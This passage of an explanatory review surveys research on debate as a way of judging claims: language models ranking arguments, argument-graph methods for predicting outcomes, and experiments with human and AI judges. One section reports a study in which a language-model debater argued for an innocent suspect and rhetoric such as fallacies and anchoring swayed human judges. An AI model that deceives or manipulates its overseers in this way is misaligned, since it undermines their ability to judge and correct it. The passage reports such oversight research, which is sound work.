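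An honest debater can lose because the rules exclude the evidence that would expose a lie. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, and liars did especially well by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a 5 fits inside an 8. The honest debater could have refuted the claim that a 5 was an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one, but the rules didn't allow it.

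The experiment shows that pixels chosen by opposing debaters can be more informative than the same number of random ones. But the pixels had no attack relations between them, and the judge never had to follow an argument.

### Language models that see the arguments but not the attacks

Judges who read a whole transcript still have to work out which statements answer which. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave language models all the arguments in a debate in their original order, without the links between them, and asked the models to rank the arguments by strength.

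Sanayei and colleagues compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a formal semantics that gives each argument a score between 0 and 1. Attackers lower the score and supporters raise it, and stronger ones have more effect. The agreement below is a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It is the average for four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

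| Debate | Number of arguments | Simple instructions | Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 online debates | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Agreement was lower in the longer debates, but length may not be the reason, since the debates were acts of a play and differed in other ways too. Instructions that helped the models reconstruct the links more accurately generally improved their rankings too.

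A formal semantics gives the same result whatever order the arguments appear in. To test whether models do too, Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the debates without changing their graphs. With the best instructions, Llama 3 70B's agreement fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the online debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model had apparently used the flow of the conversation to infer which arguments attacked which. Across the four models, agreement was also lower for arguments in the first quarter of an online debate (0.41) than in the second (0.72).

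These numbers are a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable. The QuAD ranking is also an imperfect standard, because every argument starts with a score of 0.5, however plausible it is. A model that sensibly marks down an implausible argument can therefore agree less with the ranking.

### Argument trees of depth one and two

Another approach has a language model build an argument graph and then uses a formula to compute the verdict. In ArgLLM, an earlier method of this kind, a model generates arguments for and against a claim and scores them. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma compare ArgLLM with their own method, Qnt-Arg, which starts from the speakers in a debate:

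1. At depth one, a model writes one argument from each speaker's point of view, for or against the claim.
2. At depth two, it adds one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at a first-level argument.
3. A second model gives a direct estimate of the answer, which serves as the claim's starting score. The formula then adjusts this score using the tree.

With N speakers, the tree has N + 1 nodes at depth one and 3N + 1 at depth two. The task was to predict the outcome of a debate or discussion. The table gives accuracy in percent, where "direct" means the language model answered without building a tree.

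| Outcome to predict | Direct | ArgLLM, depth 1 | ArgLLM, depth 2 | Qnt-Arg, depth 1 | Qnt-Arg, depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a reply changes an online poster's view (CMV) | 68 | 62 | 61 | 72 | 71 |
| Winner of an online debate (DebateArt) | 70 | 62 | 64 | 78 | 77 |
| Winner of a debate in Chinese (CEDAR) | 58 | 52 | 52 | 67 | 68 |
| Side that gains more audience support (IQ2) | 59 | 53 | 49 | 59 | 60 |
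| Winner of a US Supreme Court case | 77 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 81 |
| Result of a Wikipedia deletion discussion | 97 | 87 | 84 | 98 | 98 |
| All 2,186 questions | 74 | 66 | 65 | 78 | 78 |

Going from depth one to depth two raised Qnt-Arg's overall accuracy from 78.32 to 78.41 percent, or about two more correct answers out of 2,186. The second level raised accuracy on three datasets, lowered it on two and left it unchanged on one. It can still change the result of an individual debate. In one about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, two second-level rebuttals raised the final score from 0.49 to 0.53, above the threshold of 0.5. Without them, the method would have predicted the wrong winner.

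Much of Qnt-Arg's advantage comes from the second model's direct estimate. That model alone was right 76.99 percent of the time, so the depth-two tree added 1.42 percentage points. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, Qnt-Arg's accuracy fell to 74.75 percent, close to the language model's 74.38 percent without a tree. The tree helped most when the second model's confidence was low, but when that confidence was at least 80 percent, the tree corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

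These results don't show how well a judge does after reading only part of a debate. The models had the complete transcripts, except for statements that revealed the outcome, and only the generated trees were cut short. Each answer was scored against the actual outcome, so a method could score well by predicting the audience's or court's mistakes.

### Five or ten passages of evidence

Han, Xiong and Ma also varied how much evidence a model could read, giving it either the top five or the top ten passages from a search and ranking program in three fact-checking tasks. Their method for this setting, Qlt-Arg, treats each passage as an argument. If two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. The language model always receives all the evidence. If the grounded extension leaves out at least one passage, the model also receives the credibility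 scores and a list of the accepted passages.

| Task | Evidence only: 5, then 10 passages | Qlt-Arg: 5, then 10 passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CONFACT | 76.9%, 78.2% | 77.1%, 78.4% |
| AVeriTeC | 76.5%, 78.0% | 78.0%, 80.5% |
| DeepFact-Bench | 84.4%, 83.0% | 87.5%, 84.0% |

Doubling the number of passages helped slightly on two tasks and hurt on the third, with or without the graph. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained all of them in 73 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the task, so in those cases the graph ruled out no passages.

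In one case, information from the graph corrected the model's answer. The question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but a passage from the body of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. The model read both and wrongly answered yes. It answered no after receiving the credibility scores and the accepted passages, which didn't include the headline.

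This comparison is closer to partial disclosure than the comparison between tree depths, because the model with five passages lacks evidence that the other model has. But a program chose the passages by rank, whereas a debater would pick passages that favour one side.

### Order and selection in debates with human judges

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the debaters chose facts to favour their side. The 369 judges in the final sample each read a debate about one of four detective stories. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, so they had to rely on the debaters' accounts. Each side spoke three times, first presenting favourable facts, then making its case and finally rebutting the other side without new evidence.

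People identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. The first speaker won about six times in ten, whether right or wrong, although in theory and in the digit experiment, going second is an advantage. The difference in accuracy may come from the stories rather than the speaking order, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier.

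Liu and colleagues mainly tested rhetoric. They rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too much on early information. These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An ordinary debater's rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six language models. No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. Extra length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the longer versions also included an additional supporting reason, so the judges saw more of the case.

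Judges who mentioned physical evidence in their explanations were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This is only a correlation, and good reasoners may be more likely to look for such evidence. The experiment had no group that read the whole story, so it could not measure how much hiding part of it reduced accuracy.

### People and weaker models after three rounds

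In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges did benefit from short debates. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debaters wrote their statements at the same time, and each debate had two versions with the order swapped, so neither side had a systematic advantage from its position.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In consultancy, a comparison condition where a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask questions, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Because the two groups started at different levels, debate's advantage is about 19 percentage points when measured by the change in accuracy, but about 9 when measured by final accuracy.

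Another condition tested whether a debate helps people judge a related claim that it didn't cover. For example, after a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the judge had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Judges answered correctly 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the similar accuracy in the two debate conditions as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from 15 points lower to 13 points higher, so the benefit could be much smaller for claims that the debate leaves out.

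A judge's confidence was a useful but imperfect sign that they had read enough. After a debate, 61 percent of human judgments were correct, compared with 74 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. If debates stopped once the judge felt that confident, about a quarter of the verdicts would therefore still be wrong.

Weaker AI judges gave mixed results when Carro and colleagues didn't instruct them to hold a particular belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's drop from 85.3 to 79.0 percent was not significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate could help only a little because many of these models already knew the facts.

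Adding judges helped people more than it helped models. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't raise accuracy further. Enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve their final accuracy either. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

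Both 2026 studies of debate judges gave each side three turns, so neither can show whether a fourth would have changed the verdict. Carro and colleagues summarize earlier experiments with different formats. In 2022, Parrish and co-authors found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and co-authors found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Kenton and co-authors found that without such hidden information, debate didn't consistently work better than letting the judge answer directly. The studies differ in debaters, questions and access to evidence as well as length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of an extra turn.
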